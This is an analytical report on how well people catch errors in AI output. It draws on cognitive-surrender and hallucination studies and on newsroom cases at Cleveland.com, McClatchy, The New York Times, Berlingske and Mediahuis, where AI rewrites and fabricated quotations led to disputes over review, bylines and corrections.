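Experimenters decide in advance which AI answers are wrong, so they can measure whether people catch the errors, which Wang and colleagues could not do. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Including an extra online group, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. The researchers recruited them through a university laboratory and the online platform Prolific, and did not seek out journalists.

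The participants solved seven puzzles from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle, but they didn't have to open it or follow its answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

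In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use an AI chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The term overlaps with automation bias, but they intend it more broadly, for cases where a person stops deliberating altogether. Their experiments didn't measure how people reached their answers, so they can't distinguish someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading it. The 79.8% also doesn't measure how many errors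 the chatbot caused, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without any help.

The effect size needs similar care. Shaw and Nave report a Cohen's h of 0.81, which is large by convention. This statistic measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Cohen's h is 0.81 for the difference between scores with a correct chatbot (p₁ = 0.710) and with a wrong one (p₂ = 0.315). This figure combines the help from good answers with the harm from bad ones. For missed errors, the relevant comparison is between scores with a wrong chatbot (31.5%) and with no chatbot (45.8%). That difference gives an h of about 0.3, which is fairly small.

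The average drop of 14.3 points also includes people who never opened the chatbot. If having it available did not affect them, the whole drop comes from the 52.8% of cases in which someone consulted the chatbot when it was wrong. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27, so for every 100 times people consulted a wrong chatbot, they missed about 27 answers that they would otherwise have got right. The second experiment supports the assumption, since people who used the chatbot once or never scored about the same as people without it.

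Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The chatbot raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. On these figures, using it would raise average scores even if it were right only 37% of the time. But the participants were bad at these puzzles on their own. A reporter who attended the council meeting already knows what the councillor said, so she has less to gain from the AI and more to lose. A newspaper also can't make up for one false quotation with several good paragraphs.

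### Deadlines, rewards and confidence

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. People followed wrong AI answers at about the same rate with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those under time pressure were worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot under time pressure ended up with the correct answer 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than otherwise. An editor with two minutes per article may also sense that a sentence is wrong but not have time to find out what it should say.

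In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong AI answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still accepted more than half of them. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

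Feedback would be easier to build into a checking screen. Most journalists now get feedback only when somebody complains. A newsroom could tell them which errors a later reader found in work they had approved, or occasionally plant an error in a test draft and reveal it right after the check.

An "Are you sure?" checkbox looks less useful. In the first experiment, people with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 and people without it at 65, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third, people rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as sure when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Confidence was still somewhat related to correct answers, but a journalist misled by the AI will probably tick the box.

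People who trusted AI more were also more likely to surrender. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The experiments used puzzles, whereas journalists check text against sources and know that errors are possible. The chatbot was also wrong half of the time, far more often than a newsroom would tolerate. The experiments don't show whether people are better or worse at catching errors that turn up once a month. Newer models would not change the results much, since the researchers told GPT-4o when to be wrong.

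### The errors AI makes with documents

A journalist who asks an AI tool about a pile of court papers may get an answer in which each fact is correct but the overall meaning is wrong. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on this kind of work. They collected 300 documents about the American attempt to ban TikTok, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers. They asked each tool five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT could not take more than 100.

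One of the researchers then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them.

The samples were small. NotebookLM made errors in two of 15 answers, and the other two tools made errors in a combined 10 of 25. If all three were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.15). Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM's citations kept it closer to the sources, but they acknowledge that they could not separate this effect from differences in how the tools handled documents. They describe their results as directional, not as precise error rates.

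The rates are also out of date. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both with stronger models. The types of error may last longer, because they come from a mismatch between summarising a text and reporting who said what.

One main type of error was an unsupported description of a source. For example, a tool would describe a document as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text supported this. The other main type, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, was presenting someone's opinion as fact. A senator's view of the dangers of TikTok became a plain statement that TikTok was dangerous. In the story about the swimming pool, "the councillor said the roof was unsafe" would become "the roof was unsafe". If the councillor was wrong, the newspaper would then be wrong too, and the pool's owner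 might take legal action.

A few errors were cruder. ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never mentioned. Several hallucinations included fabricated quotations. These partly conflict with the researchers' conclusion that names and facts in such answers are probably accurate and that journalists should concentrate on interpretation. Journalists would be wise to check quotations too.

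Hagar and colleagues think a casual reader would miss most of these errors because they sound plausible, though they did not test this on anyone. A screen designed only for verifying names and numbers would not reveal them. It would also need to show the source passage for each sentence and identify who is speaking in that passage. The journalist could then check who made the claim and whether the document argues it or only mentions the subject.

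### Passages help, explanations mislead

A study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, bears on whether such a screen would work. It compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a source. The 162 participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, so they were again members of the public, not journalists. But the material was closer to a newsroom's, since it came from three articles about endangered animals in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

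An AI had extracted five details from each article, such as the place of the study and its main finding. The researchers replaced some of these details with plausible false ones, in one case changing Scotland to Alberta. On average, 30% of the details each person saw were wrong. Participants had to mark each detail correct or incorrect.

A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, according to an ordinary search formula that compares words. The rest saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

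Counting only the answers they judged correctly, people took 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with passages and 25 with explanations. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Explanations look like the best choice by these figures, since they save almost half the time compared with the full article and reduce accuracy only slightly.

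But overall accuracy hides which mistakes people made. Since 70% of the AI's answers were right, someone who accepted every one of them without looking would score 70%. For a newsroom, the important number is the share of wrong answers that people caught. It is possible to estimate it from the averages that Irons and colleagues report. Call the share c. Right answers that people accepted count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when one subtracts acceptance from accuracy:

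accuracy − acceptance = 0.3c − 0.3(1 − c)

People given explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, so the left side is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −5.7%. That makes c about 40%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

| What the checker saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
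| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

People given an explanation approved nearly everything and caught about half as many errors as people given passages. Checking 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, would take about 13 minutes less with explanations than with passages, but about 12 more errors would get through.

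People with passages rejected right answers more often, about one in six. This wastes a reporter's time on checking something that was already correct, but most editors would prefer that to printing an error.

The participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers rose, but they did not say they trusted the explanations more than other people trusted the passages or the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that a tool that finds evidence leaves the decision to the person, while one that also recommends a decision encourages the person to stop thinking about it. This fits Shaw and Nave's results, where the chatbot's answers also came with a short rationale.

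The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions, however. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although its output sometimes included objections. Participants therefore mistook explanations meant to defend the answers for independent checks. A model that looked for errors, like VG's second model, might mislead people less. Irons and colleagues also point to explanations that give the case for and against an answer, which have shown promise in other research.

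Passages are also limited because the search looked for paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer. It could find a sentence that supported a claim but could not show that no such sentence existed. If a tool invents a document's intended audience, for example, the screen will show the three closest paragraphs, and the journalist has to infer from their irrelevance that the claim is baseless. A short passage may also leave out the line that identifies the speaker.

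The difficulty grew when an answer drew on several parts of the article. When the answer was a place or a piece of equipment, accuracy was about the same with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that gap could be chance. Irons and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a reporter could safely check the date of a council vote against a highlighted paragraph, but would need to open the whole document to check a summary of the debate.

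## Cleveland.com and McClatchy: AI rewriting of reporters' work

At two American publishers, language models now write whole articles from reporters' material, and the reporters check the result. Cleveland.com's reporters send notes to a specialist, who drafts the story with a chatbot, so readers see only the AI-drafted version. At McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers, reporters write and publish their own stories, and the company then uses software to make further versions. At both publishers, as at Bergens Tidende, the person checking the article did the interviews and knows the facts. But many of McClatchy's reporters never wanted the new versions, and some have refused to put their names on them.

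### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

American newspapers once employed rewrite men, who wrote stories from facts that reporters phoned in from the street. Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com and Cleveland's newspaper, the Plain Dealer, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and gave the job to Joshua Newman in January 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

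A reporter gathers the material and passes it to Newman, who drafts the article with an in-house version of ChatGPT provided by the parent company, Advance Local. Newman and the reporter then both verify the draft, especially the quotations, because the desk has found that the AI gets these wrong more often than anything else.

Quinn's newsroom had already used AI tools to scan websites for leads, comment on drafts and help write first versions. It ended up with more stories than it expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. Quinn hopes the rewrite desk will let them spend less time at the keyboard. He says he doesn't want to reduce the number of journalists or publish more articles.

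Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees Newman, says reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting in the field. She cites Hannah Drown, who covers a proposed land deal in rural Lorain County and has had time to sit in farmers' kitchens and hear what the land means to them. Drown told Columbia Journalism Review that the desk's stories aren't exactly as she would have written them, but she thinks the system works well as long as she supplies correct notes and does her "due diligence".

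Atassi is describing her own project, and her figure leaves out Newman's time. If he works five days a week and each reporter gains one day, the newsroom gains time only if he serves more than five reporters, which would leave him less than a day a week to draft and check each reporter's stories. Quinn could reasonably accept a smaller gain, or a loss, if he thinks an hour of reporting in person is worth more than an hour at a desk.

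Atassi also said that errors come up in the drafts but that none had reached publication. When she said so, in February 2026, the desk had been running for about six weeks, and a clean record over six weeks is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a share *p* of published stories contained an error, the chance of finding none in *n* stories would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is below 5% only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. Suppose Newman had drafted four stories a day for 30 working days, or 120 in all. Then even an error rate of one story in 40 would be compatible with a clean record. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every error.

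### Objections to the desk

Quinn told his readers about the desk in a letter that also criticised journalism schools for not making students willing to use AI. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, responded that an editor who encourages taking writing away from reporters should resign. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but called his case against the schools anecdotal and said he had not explained how AI improves the journalism.

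Atassi's account of Drown's work answers the institute, but it is only one example. Lewis's objection is harder to answer, because reporters also test their reporting by writing it up. A reporter writing about a land deal may realise that she doesn't know who signed it, and call someone to find out. In the past, a rewrite man would have asked her. Newman can ask too, but a language model tends to write smoothly around gaps in the notes, which makes them harder for him to see.

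Gina Chua, who directs a centre for journalism at the City University of New York, thinks AI is better as an editor than as a writer but can plausibly write simple stories, especially if a human looks at them before publication. A story based on a press release about road closures would fit that description more easily than one Drown reports from people's kitchen tables.

Quinn has also suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college, so that they learn what makes a good story. The job might teach them that, but they would be checking AI drafts while still learning what to look for, like the students Wang and colleagues followed.

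Most of the desk's stories carry only the reporter's byline. A reporter who did very little, such as forwarding a press release or meeting transcript, shares the credit with "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn sees no need to disclose more, since the newsroom never told readers when it had used Microsoft Excel.

Unlike Excel, however, AI can misquote people. Quinn's rule makes more sense as a statement about responsibility. A reporter who supplied the facts and checked every sentence can answer for the story, even if AI wrote it. But the rule then depends entirely on the check, and readers can't tell which stories needed one.

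In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter at the Plain Dealer, complained that Cleveland.com had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She wrote on X that she had neither written nor reviewed it, and that it didn't draw on her past reporting. "Does cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" she asked. The site replaced her name with "Cleveland.com Express Desk" and added a note calling the byline an error, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases in the trade magazine Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). According to its profile, the desk uses AI tools, and staff review and edit the content.

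This may have been a clerical error, and Durbin did not say that the story's facts were wrong. But if staff reviewed the story, they overlooked the byline. The byline matters more on an AI-assisted story than on an ordinary one because it is the reader's only clue to who checked the facts.

### How McClatchy makes new versions of old stories

McClatchy's newspapers include the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star. Its journalists had noticed AI versions of their work before the company introduced its current tool. At the Tacoma News Tribune, a story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar reappeared with whole paragraphs subtly rewritten. The original told local readers that the dog lived in nearby Gig Harbor, while the new version was aimed at a wider audience. Kristine Sherred, a reporter there, told Columbia Journalism Review for *The Fight over AI at McClatchy*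 (2026) that this was a test on the staff's work and that nobody had told them about it.

The Content Scaling Agent, which McClatchy rolled out in early 2026, does this systematically. TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory* describes the steps. A journalist, often an editor, pastes in links to one or more published McClatchy stories, then chooses up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then writes a new version in the newspaper's house style. This version can be a bullet-point summary headed "What to Know", a script for a short video, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google.

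On 9 April, for example, the Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales its customers have weighed themselves on for decades. Eight days later it published a 212-word version in bullet points, with a link to the original and a note about AI. A version for a specific audience might also get a new headline and angle, as when a story about a school district is adapted for parents.

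Under McClatchy's policy, the reporters who worked on the original story review the new version before publication. A company negotiator told the Bee's union by email that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts" (Setty, 2026, *Erroneous AI*). One advantage of the tool over an open-ended chatbot is that it works from a story journalists have already reported and edited. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Bee and vice chair of its union, told the local public radio station CapRadio that the tool isn't supposed to use anything beyond the link it receives, and that she would expect it to hallucinate less than ChatGPT.

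That doesn't make the result useful or accurate, though. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania wrote that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. The tool later rewrote the story for people searching for things to do on Memorial Day weekend, telling them that the museum was still closed. The journalist Mark Keierleber gave this example in an interview with What's New in Publishing, *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. A reporter who checked the new article against her own would have found nothing false in it, even though there was little reason to publish it.

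The Bee's written policy is also out of date. CapRadio quotes a passage in which the Bee tells readers not to worry about hallucination because its automated content "does not use that type of technology". That reassurance makes sense for the templates the policy describes, but not for Claude, which can hallucinate.

### The error about Eric Swalwell's accusers

In April 2026 the Bee used the tool to produce an article about women who had accused Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned, of sexual assault. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, according to Setty. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The Bee later removed the line but published no correction, which Setty calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy.

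Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president for local news, gave her a different account, in which the problem was an ambiguous sentence rather than the false one Setty describes. He said that the paper's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and that an editor had changed it shortly after publication because the editor thought it "unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a certain statement was attributed to".

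The difference may be small for the women concerned, since either way a reader could credit one woman with another's statement. It matters a great deal for the company's records, because a newspaper that classifies such a case as unclear wording does not have to publish a correction or count an AI error. Its managers can then go on believing that the check works.

A summary can easily contain this kind of error even if nothing in it is invented. In a long article, names, dates and transitions keep four accounts apart. A summary drops many of these, so it can attach a true detail about one person to another. Hagar and colleagues similarly found that AI tools lost track of who had said what in a set of documents.

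The reporters' knowledge of the story may even have made the mistake harder to notice. Someone who has spent weeks on four women's accounts will recognise every detail in the sentence as true, and has to stop and ask which woman it belongs to. A colleague who had never read the story would have to look each detail up. Setty suggests another explanation, that the tool adds to reporters' work by making them hunt for mistakes they would never have made themselves. Both explanations may be right, and in either case a check by the original reporters does not guarantee that mistakes are caught.

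Other mistakes at McClatchy have been more trivial. The Bee's evening roundups have mixed up the days of the week. At the company's papers in Washington State, union members reviewed dozens of AI-made lists, including some that predated the new tool, and found errors in many. One list confused the waterfront development of Point Ruston with the city of Ruston, a reporter told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper. The union was bargaining over AI at the time, which gave it a reason to look for errors, but local readers could check the Ruston error themselves.

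### What reporters refuse when they withhold a byline

*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Bee's journalists learned of the tool when an editor asked one of them to review an AI summary of their own article. On 27 March, 31 of the union's 35 members told management they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced, using a contract clause that lets reporters who object to the use of a story take their names off it in advance. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that Chris Fusco, the executive editor, met union leaders on 1 April and confirmed that the paper would not add the journalists' names. Fusco and the union leaders also discussed letting reporters write the second version themselves.

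Other McClatchy reporters had different contracts or none, so readers saw different credits depending on the newspaper:

| Newspaper | Reporters' position in April 2026 | Credit on the tool's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento Bee | Contract lets them withhold their names | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Contract covers the use of bylines | "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
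| Centre Daily Times | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "Produced with AI assistance" |

*Credits as TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review recorded them; the Bee's varied slightly from story to story.*

The Herald's credit gives the most information about how the article was produced, and the Bee's is the clearest about who decided to publish it. The Centre Daily Times's credit is accurate, since the reporter did the reporting, but readers could easily think she wrote or approved this version. None of the three credits identifies the person who checked the text.

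Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, treats the byline mainly as credit. At a staff meeting in March, she said she would not credit AI with reporting that people had done. Where a contract lets reporters remove their names, she said, the company would use their work anyway, because "It belongs to us". Eric Nelson, a vice president, added the commercial reason that reporters' names help show Google that an article has "authority". Publishers have lost a lot of traffic because of changes to Google's search results.

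Lange treats the byline as an endorsement. She told Columbia Journalism Review for *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that she doesn't want readers to think reporters "sign off on this". She covers traffic deaths and has to ask bereaved families to trust her. She finds it revolting that her employer might then put their story through a chatbot to get "five key takeaways".

Vetter has a point about ownership, since newspapers have always reused their staff's work. If a reporter's name disappeared, readers would not learn who did the interviews. But her argument supports only a line saying who reported the original, like the one in the Herald, because an ordinary byline also implies that the named person takes responsibility for the rewritten text. Some reporters accept that responsibility. Vetter said reporters at the Wichita Eagle and the News & Observer in Raleigh rework the drafts so heavily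 that they choose to use their normal bylines, with no mention of AI.

The right to withhold a byline lets reporters take their names off an article, but not stop the newspaper from publishing it. "We're going to do it anyway," Vetter said. Bee reporters had already withdrawn their names when the Swalwell article appeared, but they still had to review it, and Farmer cited their review to defend the article. A reporter in that position gets no public credit and can't block the story, but her employer can still point to her approval if something goes wrong. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that readers never learn the reporter's name.

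Managers at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, track page views, and reporters there feared falling behind if they used the right to keep their names off the AI versions. Still, the protest changed the bylines readers see at the Bee, where an AI-made story now carries the name of an editor who had the power to leave it unpublished.

### The two arrangements side by side

| | Cleveland.com | McClatchy |
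|---|---|---|
| Who starts the rewrite | The reporter, by sending in notes | Usually an editor, from a published story |
| Who knows the facts | The reporter; the specialist sees only what she sends | The original reporter; others can read her published story |
| Who checks | The specialist and the reporter | The original reporter; at the Bee, an editor too |
| Whose name appears | The reporter's, sometimes with the Express Desk | It depends on the newspaper and its contract |
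| Who can refuse | The reporter can correct the draft; Quinn sets the rules | At some papers, the reporter can withhold her name but not the story |

*The arrangements in the spring of 2026.*

Cleveland.com's arrangement looks better for responsibility. The bylined reporter supplied the facts and has good reason to read carefully, because this will be her only article on the subject. McClatchy asks the reporter to reread her own story after she has moved on to another one, for an audience someone else chose.

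McClatchy's AI versions are easier to check, though, because an editor or reader can compare them with the original article. Cleveland.com's drafts start from a reporter's notes. If the notes leave out that a landowner was joking, Newman can't discover it, and there is no earlier article to check the draft against. Cleveland.com would do well to keep the notes with the AI draft and the published text, so that an editor could later find out where a mistake came from.

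### Who saves time

Everyone who has described the effect on working time has a stake in it. Atassi, who says the gain is an extra day a week, runs the rewrite desk. Several McClatchy journalists told Keierleber that the tool had added to their workload, and their union, the NewsGuild, makes the same complaint in *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. None of them says how long any one story takes, so their accounts are less informative than even the rough estimates from Bergens Tidende.

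The claims are still compatible, because the two companies use AI at different stages. Cleveland.com's reporters would otherwise have to write the story themselves, so an AI draft can save them time. At McClatchy the story is already written. The company's negotiator said the tool spares journalists from "manually creating alternate versions", and it is surely faster than writing them by hand. But if nobody would have written a 212-word version about supermarket scales by hand, the tool saves no time on it, and the review is extra work. The tool can therefore reduce the time each version takes and still lengthen reporters' days.

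An outside researcher could test these claims without much difficulty. Half of Cleveland.com's reporters would use the desk for a month while the others wrote their own articles, and then the groups would swap. The researcher would log everyone's hours, including Newman's, and have someone who didn't know who had drafted each article check a sample against the notes. At McClatchy, the researcher would also have to count how many of the extra versions the newspapers wanted enough to write by hand.

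McClatchy's executives make a different case for the tool, based on producing more stories rather than saving time. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," Nelson told staff in March, meaning more pages on which to sell advertising. He also said that some new versions had done better than the originals, and that the choice of audiences can show a reporter an angle she hadn't considered. According to What's New in Publishing, the tool wrote four of the company's top five articles in April. Revenue had fallen by $34 million in a year, and the number of new known users had dropped from 15 million a month to fewer than four million. These losses give the company good reason to seek more readers for each piece of reporting it has paid for.

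Keierleber, however, thinks those readers click on the AI stories without developing the loyalty that makes people subscribe. At a town hall on 6 November, executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*. Popular AI articles were not enough to reverse the decline, but the figures don't show that the tool drove anyone away, because the losses began before McClatchy introduced it and might have been worse without it.

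### From a notice period to a weekly requirement

The unions' first formal complaint was about notice. Many of their contracts require McClatchy to give them notice, usually 30 days, before it introduces a major new technology. In April 2026 the unions at the Herald, the Bee and the Star, along with those in Idaho and Washington State, filed grievances, which are formal claims that an employer has broken a contract. A notice clause gives a union time to ask questions and bargain, but it doesn't let members reject the tool. At the Charlotte Observer, union members and newsroom leaders settled the matter the same month by agreeing that use of the tool was optional.

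The Centre Daily Times was one of the first papers to test the tool, at first with a generic AI byline. In February McClatchy began putting reporters' names on the stories, and the journalists had no union contract to invoke. In late April some of them read that colleagues elsewhere were refusing to let their names be used, and within two weeks all seven had signed union cards. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* reports that they ratified their first contract less than four months after forming the union. Josh Moyer, a reporter who helped to organise it, thanked McClatchy for bargaining in good faith. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*, the journalists can now withhold their names from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

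The Washington and Idaho papers had ratified a contract in July, after a long argument, partly over the wording of a human-review clause. The contract bars McClatchy from replacing staff with AI and from disciplining journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. The second protection directly affects oversight, since the company can't punish a reporter who reviews an AI version and misses an error. It might also encourage her to report errors she finds later, but it can't protect her reputation if her name is on the story.

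On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff, about 40% of those the NewsGuild represents there, according to the NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters days after its staff won their contract. The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The Bee's contract says that AI may not lead "directly" to layoffs, and Lange pointed out how much room that word leaves. McClatchy has not attributed the cuts to AI. The cuts removed people who knew the facts behind years of published stories, so if an editor now runs one of those stories through the tool, its author may no longer be there to review the result.

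At the November town hall, executives told the remaining staff that the company's traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business and that its future depended on AI, Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. In December McClatchy made the tool compulsory at the Statesman and four Washington newspapers. Reporters there must use it at least once a week to summarise their own earlier work or get a verbal warning, according to Buchanan (2026) in *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers*, citing the Poynter Institute, a journalism training centre. The unions say the tool has made errors and the requirement breaks their contracts. Reporters at the Statesman told a local radio station the same, Luchetta (2026) reports in *Idaho Statesman reporters say AI mandate is a breach of contract*.

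Under the new rule, reporters start the rewrite instead of editors. An editor who asks for a new version has at least decided that the story deserves one, but a reporter with a weekly requirement has to find something to summarise whether or not any reader needs it. She then checks an article that she made to avoid a warning. McClatchy now proposes to discipline reporters who don't use the chatbot, although the July contract bars it from disciplining them for the chatbot's mistakes. If the Statesman's eight remaining reporters all comply, somebody there has to read at least eight more articles a week, and the layoffs left the paper with one editor.

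## Reporters using AI alone: The New York Times, Berlingske and El Espectador

McClatchy's reporters know when a text came from an AI tool, because the company asks them to review it. A reporter who opens a chatbot on her own to find a quotation or summarise a report may be the only person who knows there is AI output to check. Her editor will probably still read the story, but as her work.

### A quotation Pierre Poilievre never spoke

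On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published a story about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who had secured a majority after members of the opposition Conservatives joined his Liberal Party. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, who had supposedly said in March that the defectors should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left." The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

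Poilievre had not said this. A Times spokesperson told Michelle Cyca of The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, that the bureau chief had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*). The tool gave her links to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript of parts of it, but was actually the tool's own summary of his comments.

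The Times replaced the false quotation with a real one from a speech in April, in which Poilievre said that when a politician switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". This position is both milder and different, because he was proposing a power for voters rather than demanding that particular people resign at once, as in the false version. In its note, reproduced by Willison (2026), the Times added that he had not called the defectors turncoats in that speech.

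The day after publication, a reader called Iris had replied to the bureau chief's post on Bluesky, a social network, saying that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The correction came on 1 May, 16 days later. The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter doesn't use Bluesky regularly. That is a fair excuse for missing the message, but nobody else was likely to act on a warning posted there.

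### The check that would have caught it

The bureau chief could have caught the error by playing the video the tool had linked to and listening for the words. If she had a transcript from another source, searching it for "turncoats" would have taken seconds. Iris was able to check without access to the reporter's notes.

The link may have made the mistake easier to miss, because it looked like a citation but proved only that Poilievre had given a speech.

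The Times has not described how its editors handled the story, but editors usually rely on the reporter for the exact words of a quotation. They may ask whether it sounds like the speaker, and a summary of a politician's real views likely would.

It would help if reporters filed their stories with a note beside each quotation saying where it came from and, for a recording, the minute and second at which the person says it. An editor could then check a quotation quickly. More importantly, the bureau chief would have had to look for the passage to fill in the time, and would have discovered that it wasn't there.

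The Times already had a policy, which Cyca quotes, that any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors must review the result. Read literally, this excludes asking a tool what a politician has said, because the reporter doesn't yet have vetted facts to begin with. The spokesperson would not tell Cyca whether reporters may publish AI-generated text if they check it first.

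The Times wrote in its note that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". She had the power to do so, unlike the McClatchy reporters who must review articles they can't stop, so this is not a moral crumple zone. But the policy also gives editors a duty, and the Times didn't mention them.

### When the source never reached the tool

Berlingske, a Danish daily, bans AI for "direct article production" but allows it for research and summaries. In May 2026 one of its journalists used a tool meant to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article. Tobitt reports that the earlier article was not included and that the tool made up its results. The paper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said that Berlingske requires a journalist to process whatever its AI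 tools produce, and that this had clearly not happened.

The journalist began by summarising an old article, which the rules allow as research. It becomes article production once someone pastes the summary into a story, and an editor who sees only the finished text can't tell when that happened. Checking the summary would have been unusually easy here because the source was in the newspaper's own archive. A fixed rule in the software could also have prevented the error by blocking summaries until the user had attached a document.

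Peter Vandermeersch also had the original sources. He is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former chief executive of the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. By 2026 he was Mediahuis's fellow for journalism and society, and wrote about journalism on the newsletter platform Substack. Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, went through 53 of his posts and found that 15 contained quotations he could not verify. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch in March. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, describes the texts as articles for Mediahuis, but Tobitt places them on Vandermeersch's Substack, where he was presumably his own editor.

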